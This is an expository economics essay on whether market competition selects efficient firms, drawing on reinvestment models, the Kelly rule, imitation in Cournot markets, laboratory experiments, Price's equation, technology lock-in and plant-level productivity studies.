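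Dutta and Radner disagree with Nelson and Winter partly because they define profit differently. Nelson and Winter mean what a firm earns, while Dutta and Radner mean what it pays its owners. Dutta and Radner accept that firms that maximised earnings would win in a version of the Nelson and Winter model where firms were fully rational. But a firm that cared only about the present value of its earnings would never pay a dividend. So competition may favour firms that earn a lot but pay little of it to their owners, which is not what most owners want.

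The answer also depends on whether one counts firms or wealth. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. Alchian's travellers were either on the road or stranded, so his example gave no reason to separate the two measures.

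### How inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones

Even without bad luck, reinvestment can go wrong, because prices change as capital moves. Blume and Easley show this with four firms that turn one input into two goods. The input can be thought of as steel, and the goods as bolts and nuts. Buyers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, so a surplus of bolts is almost worthless.

Firm 1 makes mostly bolts and firm 2 makes mostly nuts. Firms 3 and 4 are less specialised and waste steel, because firms 1 and 2 together could always make more of both goods from the same amount of steel. An efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2.

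But suppose firm 1 has a good year and expands. There are now too many bolts, so their price collapses and firm 1 makes a heavy loss. The next year it can afford little steel, so bolts are scarce, nuts are in surplus, and firm 2 makes the heavy loss. If buyers are inflexible enough, these swings never die out. Suppose steel costs 1 a unit, and bolts sell for 2.4 and nuts for 0.2 in one year, with the prices reversed the next. These prices are invented, but the outputs are from Blume and Easley's example.

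| Firm | Bolts per unit of steel | Nuts per unit of steel | Takings when bolts are dear | Takings when nuts are dear | Capital after two years, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.32 | 2.41 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.19 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.74 | 1.50 |

Firms 1 and 2 have the best years but also the worst, and a firm that has lost most of its capital has little left to invest when prices turn in its favour. If the two firms merged and split their steel equally between the two methods, they would take 1.37 in one year and 1.43 in the next. Their capital would grow to 1.95, well ahead of firm 4. Blume and Easley likewise find that a merger of firms 1 and 2 would eliminate the wasteful firms. Without a merger, the market fails to coordinate the two efficient methods, which complement each other.

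In their simulations, prices are determined within the model. Firm 4 begins to survive when a 10 percent rise in the relative price of one good changes the proportions in which people buy the goods by only about 3.6 percent. When the change is about 1.2 percent or less, both efficient firms disappear and only firms 3 and 4 remain. In one simulation, someone discovers firm 1's method in an economy with only the two wasteful firms. She loses her capital even if she starts with a third of the economy's total.

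Most goods are easier to substitute than these, so the example is more a warning about a general argument than a description of ordinary industries. The warning is still serious, because every firm in the example can be choosing its most profitable option, and the example involves no luck, fraud or monopoly.

Selection matters only if some investors forecast wrongly. Investors with foresight would take their money out of bolts before the price collapsed, and Blume and Easley agree that if all investors forecast correctly, badly run firms never get any money. There are then no such firms for competition to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, badly run firms last for as long as the investors who believe in them stay in the market.

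Those investors may last a long time. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, one investor always expects the prices that would hold if everybody forecast correctly. The other is mistaken and puts an eighth of his money into a technology that produces a fifth less than one he could have chosen. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if she starts with more than 99.94 percent of it. Otherwise her share eventually moves between roughly 38 and 71 percent, and the less productive technology keeps its funding. She fails to take over because the other investor's mistakes make actual prices differ from the ones she expects. Blume and Easley picked her investment rule to produce this result, and under some other rules she would win.

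### Why the bet with the best average can end in ruin

The wasteful firms beat the efficient ones because each year's return multiplies a firm's capital, so one very bad year can cancel several good ones. The same arithmetic applies to a gambler with a favourable bet.

Suppose a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, and someone offers even odds, so a winning stake of 1 earns a profit of 1 and a losing stake is gone. A gambler bets the same fraction f of her money on heads in every round. On average each round multiplies her wealth by

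0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

This is largest when f is 1, meaning she bets everything. Her expected wealth then grows by 20 percent a round, and after ten rounds it is about 6.2 times what she started with. The average is that high because she has a 0.6 percent chance of winning all ten rounds, which would leave her with 1,024 times her original money. Otherwise she has nothing, and if she keeps playing this way, she is certain to be ruined eventually.

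To see what will happen to her in the long run, count wins and losses. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds she wins about 60 percent of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth grows each round by about

g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is largest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, so she should bet a fifth of her money. Since g(0.2) is about 0.020, her wealth then grows by about 2 percent a round.

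| Fraction bet | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

Economists and gamblers call this the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. The gambler who bets 40 percent has twice the expected return of the one who bets 20 percent, but she slowly loses her money.

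This helps to explain why high average returns are poor evidence that a strategy will survive. In 1990 Bradford DeLong and three colleagues showed that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher expected returns than rational traders, because their mistakes lead them to take more risk. Blume and Easley point out that these higher expected returns do not show that the mistaken traders will survive.

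The arithmetic alone does not establish that a person should follow the Kelly rule. Someone who plays only once and cares only about the average should bet everything. Alchian's owner had to decide how to compare ranges of outcomes, but repeated reinvestment favours the strategy with the highest average logarithm of growth, whatever she prefers.

### Which traders survive

Kelly's gambler faced fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on how traders bet. Suppose that before each coin toss, traders can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads or a ticket that pays 1 if it lands tails. The price of a ticket equals the fraction of all the money bet that is on that outcome. If half the money is on heads, a heads ticket costs 0.5.

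Anna knows the coin's true chances and puts 60 percent of her money on heads and 40 percent on tails. At even odds this equals a Kelly bet of 20 percent on heads, because 40 percent on each side cancels out. Ben thinks the coin is fair and splits his money equally. Whatever the tickets cost, heads multiplies Anna's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In ten typical rounds, with six heads and four tails, she gains about 22 percent on him, which is again about 2 percent a round. If she starts with 1 percent of the money, she needs around 230 rounds to reach half.

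In 1992 Blume and Easley proved a general version of this. The market selects for the rule that gives the highest expected growth in the logarithm of a trader's share of wealth. If only one trader uses the best rule, that trader eventually owns almost everything, and prices come to reflect that trader's beliefs. Among traders who save equally, the best rule is Anna's, which divides money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

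But a rational trader need not follow Anna's rule. Carla also knows that the chance of heads is 60 percent, but she enjoys risk and puts 90 percent of her money on heads every time. In ten typical rounds her wealth falls by about 95 percent relative to Ben's. If they save at the same rate, Ben eliminates Carla because he bets more cautiously, even though he is wrong about the coin.

This standard penalises risk more heavily than expected profit does. Unlike profit, it concerns a trader's share, which can also rise because somebody else has lost money or been harmed. Blume and Easley conjecture that when firms' earnings are uncertain, reinvestment will similarly favour those with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, not the highest expected profit.

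Later results were better for traders with correct beliefs. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade in advance on every possible event. Traders in these models choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and their attitude to risk no longer affects whether they survive. A rational trader like Carla would do better in these models than in the example with equal saving.

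Anna is certain that about 60 percent of a very long series of tosses will be heads, and Ben is certain that about half will be. Both are therefore happy for Ben to give up the wealth he would have if Anna's prediction came true, in return for more wealth if his own did. Anna's prediction comes true, so she ends up with all the wealth.

Survival also depends on patience. Ben's mistake about the coin costs him about 2 percent a round relative to Anna. If her discount rate is higher than his by more than that 2 percent, he will outlast her despite his mistake.

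The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose some traders are far too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. At that price, rational traders may sensibly choose to spend more now and save less. The optimists keep saving, so the rational traders' share of wealth can shrink towards zero.

Knowledge can also be costly. If prices reveal everything that well-informed traders know, other people can learn it from the prices for free. Blume and Easley describe a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders have to pay for their information and uninformed traders do not disappear. A firm that spends heavily on finding its most profitable method could be in a similar position if its rivals can watch and copy it.

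## Is there any one quantity that competition maximises?

If competition gives the surviving methods an end, it should keep increasing some quantity, which economists call a maximand. Profit is the obvious candidate, but the models of reinvestment have already produced others, such as the average logarithm of growth, which the Kelly rule maximises. A maximand is harder to find when there are only a few competitors and each one's success depends directly on what the others do.

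### Winning by earning less

In reply to Friedman, Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) that a firm can improve its chances against its rivals by giving up profit. The argument applies to firms with market power, meaning those large enough for their own output to affect the price.

Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its output alone. A firm that switched to either 3 or 5 units would earn 15.

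Now one firm makes 5 units anyway. The price drops to 3, so this firm earns 15 and its rival earns 12. Its own profit has fallen by 1 and its rival's by 4. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful", but the owner need not intend any harm and may just have overestimated demand.

Whether the spiteful firm outlasts its rival depends on how much a firm must earn to survive. If each firm also pays a rent of 13, both can cover it at the start, but only the spiteful firm can after the change. With a rent of 11 both would survive, and with a rent of 15.5 both would close. Alchian's test of positive profit is absolute, so relative payoff, meaning a firm's payoff compared with its rivals', matters here only when the rent falls between the two firms' earnings before rent. It matters more directly if firms copy whichever firm is ahead.

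A rival that responds sensibly can fall even further behind. Suppose everyone knows that the first firm will make 6 units whatever happens. The rival's most profitable response is to make 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. By refusing to adjust, the first firm earns more than the 16 it earned at the Nash equilibrium. *Competitor Orientation and the Evolution of Business Markets* reports that, where reputation matters, firms that focus on beating their rivals can thrive even in markets that reward only profit.

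The problem shrinks as the number of sellers grows. With n firms at the Nash equilibrium, the price in this market is 12/(n + 1), which is 4 with two firms, 1 with eleven and about 0.12 with a hundred. One firm among a hundred can do little harm to the others, so Schaffer's objection matters most in concentrated industries.

### Copying the leader

*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996; published as an article in 1997) studies firms that usually copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment. In the long run, all of them choose the output that would maximise profit if no firm could affect the price. Economists call this the competitive outcome, or Walrasian, after Léon Walras. In the example, each firm produces 6 units and the price is zero.

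| Output of the two firms | Price | Profits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | One firm tries 5 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 and 12 | The other copies it |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 | One firm tries 6 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 and 5 | The other copies it |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Nobody copies a change |

If one firm steps back from 6 to 5, the price rises to 1 and both firms are better off. But the firm that stepped back earns 5 and the other earns 6, so the other has no leader to copy. A little algebra gives the general rule. If the firms make x and y units, the first firm's lead over the second is

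(x − y)(12 − x − y) = (6 − y)² − (6 − x)²

The firm whose output is nearer to 6 is therefore always ahead, as long as the price is above zero. So imitation maximises nearness to 6 in this market, while profit falls from 16 to nothing. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) explains that Schaffer had already noticed the general pattern. A strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense if a player who alone departs from it does no better than those who keep to it. The stable strategies are the equilibria of a different game, in which each player tries to maximise its lead.

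Buyers gain from this. Economists measure the total benefit from a market by adding sellers' profits to the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what buyers pay. That total is 64 when the firms together make 8 units and 72, its maximum, when they make 12. One might conclude that competition maximises total benefit, even though the surviving firms make no profit.

However, Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to a class of games that includes contests for favours and the use of common resources. Suppose two firms share a government subsidy of 16 in proportion to what each spends on lobbyists. At the Nash equilibrium, each spends 4 and receives 8, for a profit of 4. If one raises its spending to 5, its profit falls to about 3.9, but its rival's falls further, to about 3.1, so the rival copies it. The copying can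 continue until each spends 8, when their lobbying costs equal the whole subsidy and nobody has got cheaper goods in return. The same rule of copying the more profitable firm therefore benefits outsiders in one market and wastes resources in the other.

### What people do in laboratory markets

Experimenters can test these predictions by controlling what each seller sees. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put 120 people into markets of four sellers for 40 rounds. Total output was 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. When sellers knew the demand and costs but saw only their rivals' combined output, total output averaged about 83 over the last 20 rounds. When they could also see each rival's output and profit, it averaged about 92.

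Other groups saw their rivals' results but had only a rough description of the market. They averaged about 96, excluding one group in which a participant kept flooding the market. Groups that saw their rivals' results but knew nothing about the market overshot to 139 and lost money, probably because some participants did not understand the task. In general, seeing rivals' results made competition fiercer, and knowing more about demand and costs made it milder.

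Output also depends on whose results people can see. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, put 162 people in markets of three and regrouped them each round. The Nash output was 30 per seller and the competitive output was 40. Some participants could see the results of the two rivals in their own market, some could see only those of people in the same position in other markets, and some could see both. Over the last 30 rounds, average output was 33.6 in the first group, 30.7 in the second and 32.3 in the third.

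The difference arises because copying success can favour either relative payoff or absolute profit, depending on whose success people copy. A seller who goes above 30 when everyone else is at 30 earns more than her two rivals, because she hurts them more than herself. But she earns less than a seller in another market who stays at 30, so someone who looks at other markets has no reason to copy her. Similarly, a baker is more likely to pick up methods that make money by copying a shop in another town than by copying the shop across the street, whose methods may work by damaging its neighbours.

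The differences were much smaller than the theory predicts, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices copied nobody. The theory's prediction can also fail when firms' costs differ slightly. If one firm has slightly lower fixed costs, the others may copy its output even though its advantage comes from those costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that even a tiny cost advantage can allow any output to become common, provided firms can vary their output in small enough steps. But when they gave one of three sellers a hidden bonus in the laboratory, it made no significant difference. With or without the bonus, the most common choice was 40, which gives zero profit if everyone makes it, and average profits were around 40 percent below the Nash level.

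These experiments lasted about an hour, and longer ones turned out differently. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) shortened each round to four seconds so that 72 participants could play 1,200 rounds. In markets with two sellers, the Nash output was 3 each and the competitive output was 6. Median output fell from 4.5 in the first 50 rounds to 0.4 in the last 50, while median profit rose from about 24 to 69. Participants had stopped copying the most profitable seller and started matching what their rivals did. Matching makes restraint profitable, because when one seller expands output, her rival soon does too.

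Collusion is harder with more sellers. In Friedman and colleagues' three-seller markets, output fell below the Nash level but did not usually reach full collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, again found collusion between pairs of sellers, although only three of their six pairs sustained it. None of their six four-seller markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the Nash level.

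So people can learn to abandon a rule that leaves everyone poor. But *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) finds that even when selection acts on rules instead of outputs, it does not settle on a single result. In the paper's model, each firm either copies the most profitable output or chooses the output that would earn it the most given what the others did last time. Firms also occasionally reconsider which rule to use, judging each by the average profit it has brought since its user adopted it.

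In the two-seller example, suppose both firms copy and have earned nothing for nine rounds at 6 units each. One owner switches to the most profitable reply, makes 3 units and earns 9. Her rival earns 18, but copying has earned him an average of only 1.8 over the ten rounds, so her rule looks better than his. If he adopts it, both firms move to 4 units. Later, one firm may switch back to copying by mistake. It still makes 4 units and earns as much as its rival, so the rival may switch too, and copying can then take both back to 6. If firms make mistakes about rules less often than about outputs, the market keeps returning to both 4 and 6 in the long run. If both mistakes are equally common, a range of other outputs can persist too.

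### When selection lowers the average

Competition does not always raise the average success of the whole population, which is another candidate besides individual profit. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

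Let p be the share of cooperators in a large population where players meet at random. A cooperator gets 3p on average, and a defector gets 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. A defector therefore always does better, by 1 + p. The average payoff across the population is 1 + 3p − p².

| Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
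| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

If 1 percent of players defect at the start and each player leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, defectors make up more than half the population after nine rounds and over 99 percent after thirteen. The average payoff falls every round, from almost 3 to almost 1. The Staffordshire potters described a similar trap in their petition.

As with imitation, the outcome depends on who meets whom. Suppose that with probability r a player meets someone of the same type, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If r is above one half, cooperators do better whatever the mix of types, and selection raises the average payoff to 3 instead, even though the payoffs in the game are the same.

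### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

A famous result in biology seems to contradict the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician Ronald Fisher stated that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, so it is never negative. Many readers therefore took Fisher to have proved that natural selection always raises average fitness.

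The arithmetic works for firms whose returns are fixed. Suppose half of an industry's capital is in firms that earn 10 percent a year and half is in firms that earn 5 percent, for an average of 7.5 percent. If all the firms reinvest everything they earn, the better firms hold about 51.2 percent of the capital a year later, and the average has risen to about 7.56 percent. The average keeps rising until the weaker firms have almost vanished, and it rises fastest when the two groups hold about equal amounts of capital, because the variance in returns is then largest.

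But this assumes that a firm's return stays the same as the mix of firms changes. Blume and Easley used an example of bolts and nuts to show that it may not. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone does worse as the number of defectors grows.

A numerical example separates the two effects. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of cooperators, who get 1.5 each, and defectors, who get 3. After one round of copying, two-thirds of the population defect. If the payoffs had stayed the same, the average would have risen from 2.25 to 2.5. Fisher's variance measures only this increase of 0.25. But with fewer cooperators, the payoffs drop to 1 and 2.33, so the average falls to 1.89.

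In 1972 the theorist George Price argued that Fisher had meant only the change in average fitness that selection would cause if everything else stayed fixed. Fisher himself had written that a deteriorating environment could cancel the improvement. On Price's reading, which many biologists now accept, the theorem is correct but doesn't imply that average fitness goes up.

Price had also published a more general equation in 1970. Let w be a type's fitness, measured by how many copies it leaves, and let z be any trait that one can measure. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. Then

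w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if fitter types tend to have more of the trait and negative if they tend to have less. The last term is the average change in the trait between parents and their copies, weighted by how many copies each parent has.

Suppose half the bakeries in a city use 10 hours of labour a batch and half use 6. Each 10-hour bakery leaves one bakery in the next period, and each 6-hour bakery leaves 1.2 on average, because some open branches. The covariance is −0.2 and average fitness is 1.1, so with perfect copying average labour falls from 8 hours to about 7.82. Now suppose the bakeries descended from the 6-hour ones copy imperfectly and use 6.5 hours. The last term is then 0.3, and average labour rises to about 8.09 hours, even though selection still favours bakeries that use less labour.

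Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for bakeries, genes and prisoner's dilemmas alike. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance in fitness, which is Fisher's quantity, and the last term covers everything else. But the equation holds whether the average rises or falls, so it does not imply that anything reaches a maximum. Predicting where a population will end up also requires knowing why some types leave more copies and how that changes as they spread.

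### When the order of arrival picks the winner

In the prisoner's dilemma, a type does worse as it becomes more common. But many technologies become more useful as they spread, because users can share spare parts, training and compatible equipment. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how small accidents can then determine which technology wins.

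Suppose bakers arrive one at a time and choose between two new ovens, X and Y. If nobody else had either oven, half the bakers would value X at 4 more than Y, and the other half would value Y at 4 more than X. Each earlier purchase of an oven adds 1 to its value, because repairers learn how to fix it. At first, every baker picks the oven she naturally prefers, so the lead moves up and down like a tally of coin tosses. After 25 arrivals on average, one oven gets 5 ahead. From then on, even the bakers who naturally prefer the other oven choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. Nobody could predict which oven would win, even if they knew everything about the ovens and the bakers' preferences.

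The winner can also be worse for everyone. Suppose all bakers are alike, and X is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each purchase, while Y starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first baker chooses X, and so does everyone after her. After 100 purchases X is worth 20, but Y would have been worth 34. The bakers have reached a local maximum, like Alchian's near-sighted grasshopper climbing the nearest rock.

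Paul David had already suggested a real case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY layout spread with Remington's typewriters from the 1870s. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought machines most typists could use. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched to it, even though David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

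Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious faults in the Navy study and reported that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, in which typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias, but the evidence that QWERTY causes a large loss is now weak.

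Liebowitz and Margolis also replied more generally that if a rival technology is much better, somebody can profit by helping it get started. In the oven example, the maker of Y could pay the first baker 6 to choose it, the second 5.7, and so on until the twenty-first baker, who would need no subsidy, at a total cost of 63. A maker who expected hundreds of customers could easily recover that by charging more later. This will not always work, because the maker has to see the opportunity, raise the money and stop imitators from selling the same oven. As with Penrose's objection to Alchian, the outcome depends on someone noticing a profit that others have missed.

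Their criticism makes it less likely that markets often get stuck with much worse technologies when a better one is known and affordable. It weakens Arthur's main result much less. If X and Y are equally good, no one has a reason to pay for a switch, and the order in which the bakers arrive still determines which oven they all use.

### When a single maximand exists

Competition can even produce a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, players who always switch to whatever just beat them return to their first choice after three switches, so no score assigned to the three choices can rise with every switch. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported such a cycle in 1996 among side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates successfully against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated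 males. Over six years, each type became common in turn.

A theorem by Duersch and colleagues specifies exactly when this problem arises for two competitors. They were studying a player who copies the opponent's last move whenever the opponent did better. In an earlier experiment with a two-seller market, people had easily beaten every computer program except one that followed this rule. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in games with a finite number of options, a perfectly informed opponent can build an unlimited lead over the imitator if and only if the game contains a set of options in which each one loses to another in the set, as in rock-paper-scissors.

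The options can be ranked so that each loses only to options above it if and only if no options beat one another in a cycle. The imitator climbs this ranking every time it copies a winning move, so position in the ranking is a quantity that competition maximises. In the two-seller market, options nearer to 6 rank higher, and in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting ranks above cooperating. Each game therefore has such a quantity, but the two have in common only that they describe what wins, and neither measures how well anyone is doing.

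Competition maximises something people might care about, such as average payoff, only under further conditions. Average payoff rises if each type's payoff is fixed, as with the firms that earn 10 and 5 percent. It also rises if both sides of every encounter get the same payoff, though it may stop at a local peak. Suppose two firms get 2 each if they both use format Y, 1 each if they both use format X, and nothing if their formats differ. If more than a third of firms initially use Y, it spreads and the average rises to 2, but if fewer than a third do, X spreads and the average rises only to 1.

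Competition maximises a firm's own profit in a narrower range of cases. It does so where firms are too small to affect one another, or where they copy successful firms in other markets. It also does so where competitors divide a fixed total, since none can then gain on the others without gaining in absolute terms. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2008) compares Schaffer's stability with Nash equilibrium in games where players divide a fixed total and in games where they have only weak effects on each other.

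Even then, the prices and rules have to stay stable for long enough. If the price of fuel rises, competition may start to remove a method it had been spreading.

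## Are the survivors more efficient when efficiency is measured separately?

Economists can use theory to work out when competition would favour efficient firms, but they need records of real firms to measure how much it does. They also need a measure of efficiency that does not depend on which firms survived. Official statistics rarely provide such a measure, and one well-known method does without it by treating survival itself as the evidence of efficiency.

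### Stigler's survivor technique

In the 1950s economists compared the costs of small and large firms to find out how large a firm had to be to produce cheaply. Smith (1955), in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale*, found the results "indefinite and disappointing". Firms divide shared costs among their products by different rules, and they rarely make exactly the same product. In figures from the 1940s, the four largest American tyre makers spent 69 percent more per tyre on selling and administration than ten other makers. The extra spending may have been wasteful, or it may have paid for the advertising that made buyers prefer the four firms' tyres.

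Milton Friedman saw a deeper problem, which he described in a comment printed with the survey. Suppose investors expect 10 percent a year, and someone spends 1,000 on a bakery that is too big for its town and earns only 50 a year above its running costs. She sells it for 500. The new owner earns 50 a year on 500, the normal 10 percent, so his accounts don't show that the bakery is too big. A valuable patent has the opposite effect, because it raises the price of the firm, and that higher price becomes a cost to the buyer. Friedman concluded that such accounts reveal how investors value firms and very little about which size produces most cheaply. If someone asks which firms have the lowest costs, in the sense in which firms want low costs, he thought the obvious answer was "firms of existing size".

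He suggested watching how the mix of sizes changes over time instead. Stigler (1958), in *The Economies of Scale*, made a similar idea into a practical method, the survivor technique. The researcher sorts firms by size and records each size class's share of the industry's output at two dates. Classes that gain share count as efficient, and those that lose it as inefficient. If bakeries with 10 to 50 workers go from 35 to 50 percent of a city's bread while smaller ones drop from 40 to 25 percent, the smaller ones count as too small to be efficient. The method needs no cost figures, but it relies on the assumption that competition between sizes "sifts out the more efficient enterprises" (Stigler 1958, quoted in Tellusant's *Diseconomies of Scale*).

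Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose a city has four bakeries with 100 workers each, and every year, by chance, half of the bakeries of each size grow by half and the rest shrink by half. After two years they have 225, 75, 75 and 25 workers. The largest now employs 56 percent of the city's bakers, although it was never better than the others. Economists study growth that is unrelated to size under the name Gibrat's law. Giordano (2003), in *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale*, treats it as a separate subject from survivor analysis, but the two overlap whenever luck is strong enough to move firms between size classes.

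### Is "the efficient survive" true by definition?

Even without luck, the survivor technique could never show that a size losing market share was efficient. If it is the only measure of efficiency, then "efficient sizes gain market share" just repeats the definition. *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) acknowledges that the technique uses a wider idea of efficiency than the traditional theory of the firm, and that the technique's main critics point to other causes of market success. Medium-sized bakeries might gain market share because a new regulation is too expensive for small ones, or because medium-sized bakeries can underpay workers who have no other job options.

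Stigler accepted much of this. He defined an efficient size as one that copes with whatever problems owners face, including strikes and regulation. He also recognised that a size could prosper through monopoly power without being efficient for society. His position is consistent, but it means his results cannot show whether competition favours firms that get more from their resources.

Biologists have had the same trouble with "the survival of the fittest". If "the fittest" just means those that survive, the phrase explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the classical problem of fitness. The usual reply, as the blog post *tautology 3 the problem spreads* recounts, is to define fitness by expected rather than actual reproduction. Fitness is then a disposition, like fragility. A type can be fit and still die out through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never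 break.

Researchers can also estimate a disposition before the outcome. For example, the doubling times in the RNA experiments that Lewontin reports are enough to predict which strand will take over in a new test tube, and the prediction could be wrong. An economist could use the sizes, wages and ovens of bakeries in 2010 to estimate each one's chance of lasting until 2015, then test the estimates on bakeries in another city. If fitness is defined as a disposition, Borel's last pairs of coin-tossers were no fitter than the pairs that dropped out in the first minute.

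The blog post lists some remaining doubts, such as how anyone identifies an expected rate and how a disposition can cause anything. The reply turns "the fit survive" into a claim that evidence could contradict, but it has a more practical limitation for firms, because fitness still covers everything that improves a firm's chances. A bakery may be fit because it has the only site beside the railway station, or because its owner's brother runs the bank. To find out whether efficient firms survive, economists have to measure efficiency itself before they know the outcome, then see how well it predicts survival.

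### Counting concrete instead of money

Most data on firms record output only in money, so economists usually measure productivity by comparing a firm's sales with its inputs. This can be badly misleading. Suppose two concrete plants each spend 5,000 on the same inputs.

| Plant | Loads of concrete | Price per load | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 110 | 45 | 4,950 | −50 |
| D | 100 | 52 | 5,200 | 200 |

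Plant C gets more concrete from its inputs but loses money. When it closes, a researcher with only the sales figures will record that the market removed the less productive plant.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this by using US manufacturing censuses, which recorded physical quantities as well as sales for some plants. They chose eleven products that vary little between makers: cardboard boxes, white bread, carbon black, roasted coffee, ready-mixed concrete, oak flooring, petrol, block ice, processed ice, plywood and raw cane sugar. They excluded very small plants and any that earned less than half their revenue from the product. This left 17,669 observations, each for one plant in one census year.

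For each plant they calculated

log productivity = log output − (a log labour + b log capital + c log materials + d log energy)

where a, b, c and d are the shares of each input in the industry's costs. If labour makes up 20 percent of costs, a plant that uses 10 percent more labour than its rival for the same output counts as about 2 percent less productive. With physical output in the formula, the result is physical productivity, and with sales it is revenue productivity.

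Even physical productivity still depends partly on prices. The cost shares depend on input prices, so a higher fuel price could still change which of two plants ranks first, as it did for methods A and B. Foster and colleagues also measured materials and energy by what the plant spent on them, so a plant that pays more for its cement looks less productive. But they removed the output price, which is the price most likely to make popularity or market power look like efficiency.

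Plants with high physical productivity charged less, probably because they passed on some of their savings. Revenue productivity therefore understates their advantage. It also understates the advantage of new plants, which got more output from their inputs than established plants did but charged lower prices. The price gap was over 5 percent when Foster and colleagues gave more weight to plants with higher revenue. These lower prices may explain why earlier studies often found new plants no more productive than old ones, a result that had led some economists to conclude that new plants need time to learn.

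### What keeps a plant open

In an average five-year period, 19.6 percent of the plants closed or left the industry. Foster and colleagues estimated how this risk varied with each plant's measured characteristics at the start of the period. The table shows the fall in the risk, in percentage points, for a plant one standard deviation above average on each characteristic. A standard deviation measures how far plants typically are from the average.

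| One standard deviation more of | On its own | Allowing for another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity | 1.4 | |
| Physical productivity | 1.0 | 1.6 (allowing for price), 1.2 (allowing for demand) |
| Price | 0.4 | 1.2 (allowing for physical productivity) |
| Demand | 5.0 | 5.0 (allowing for physical productivity) |

So the survivors are more efficient even when efficiency is measured independently of survival. This supports the modest claim that competition removes some methods because they waste resources. But the effect is small. A plant one standard deviation above average in physical productivity still has about an 18.4 percent chance of leaving within five years.

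Physical productivity and price are each more strongly related to a plant's survival when the estimate includes both. A low price can reflect low costs, which help a plant survive, or weak demand for its product, which makes survival less likely. Among plants with the same physical productivity, a low price mainly reflects weak demand.

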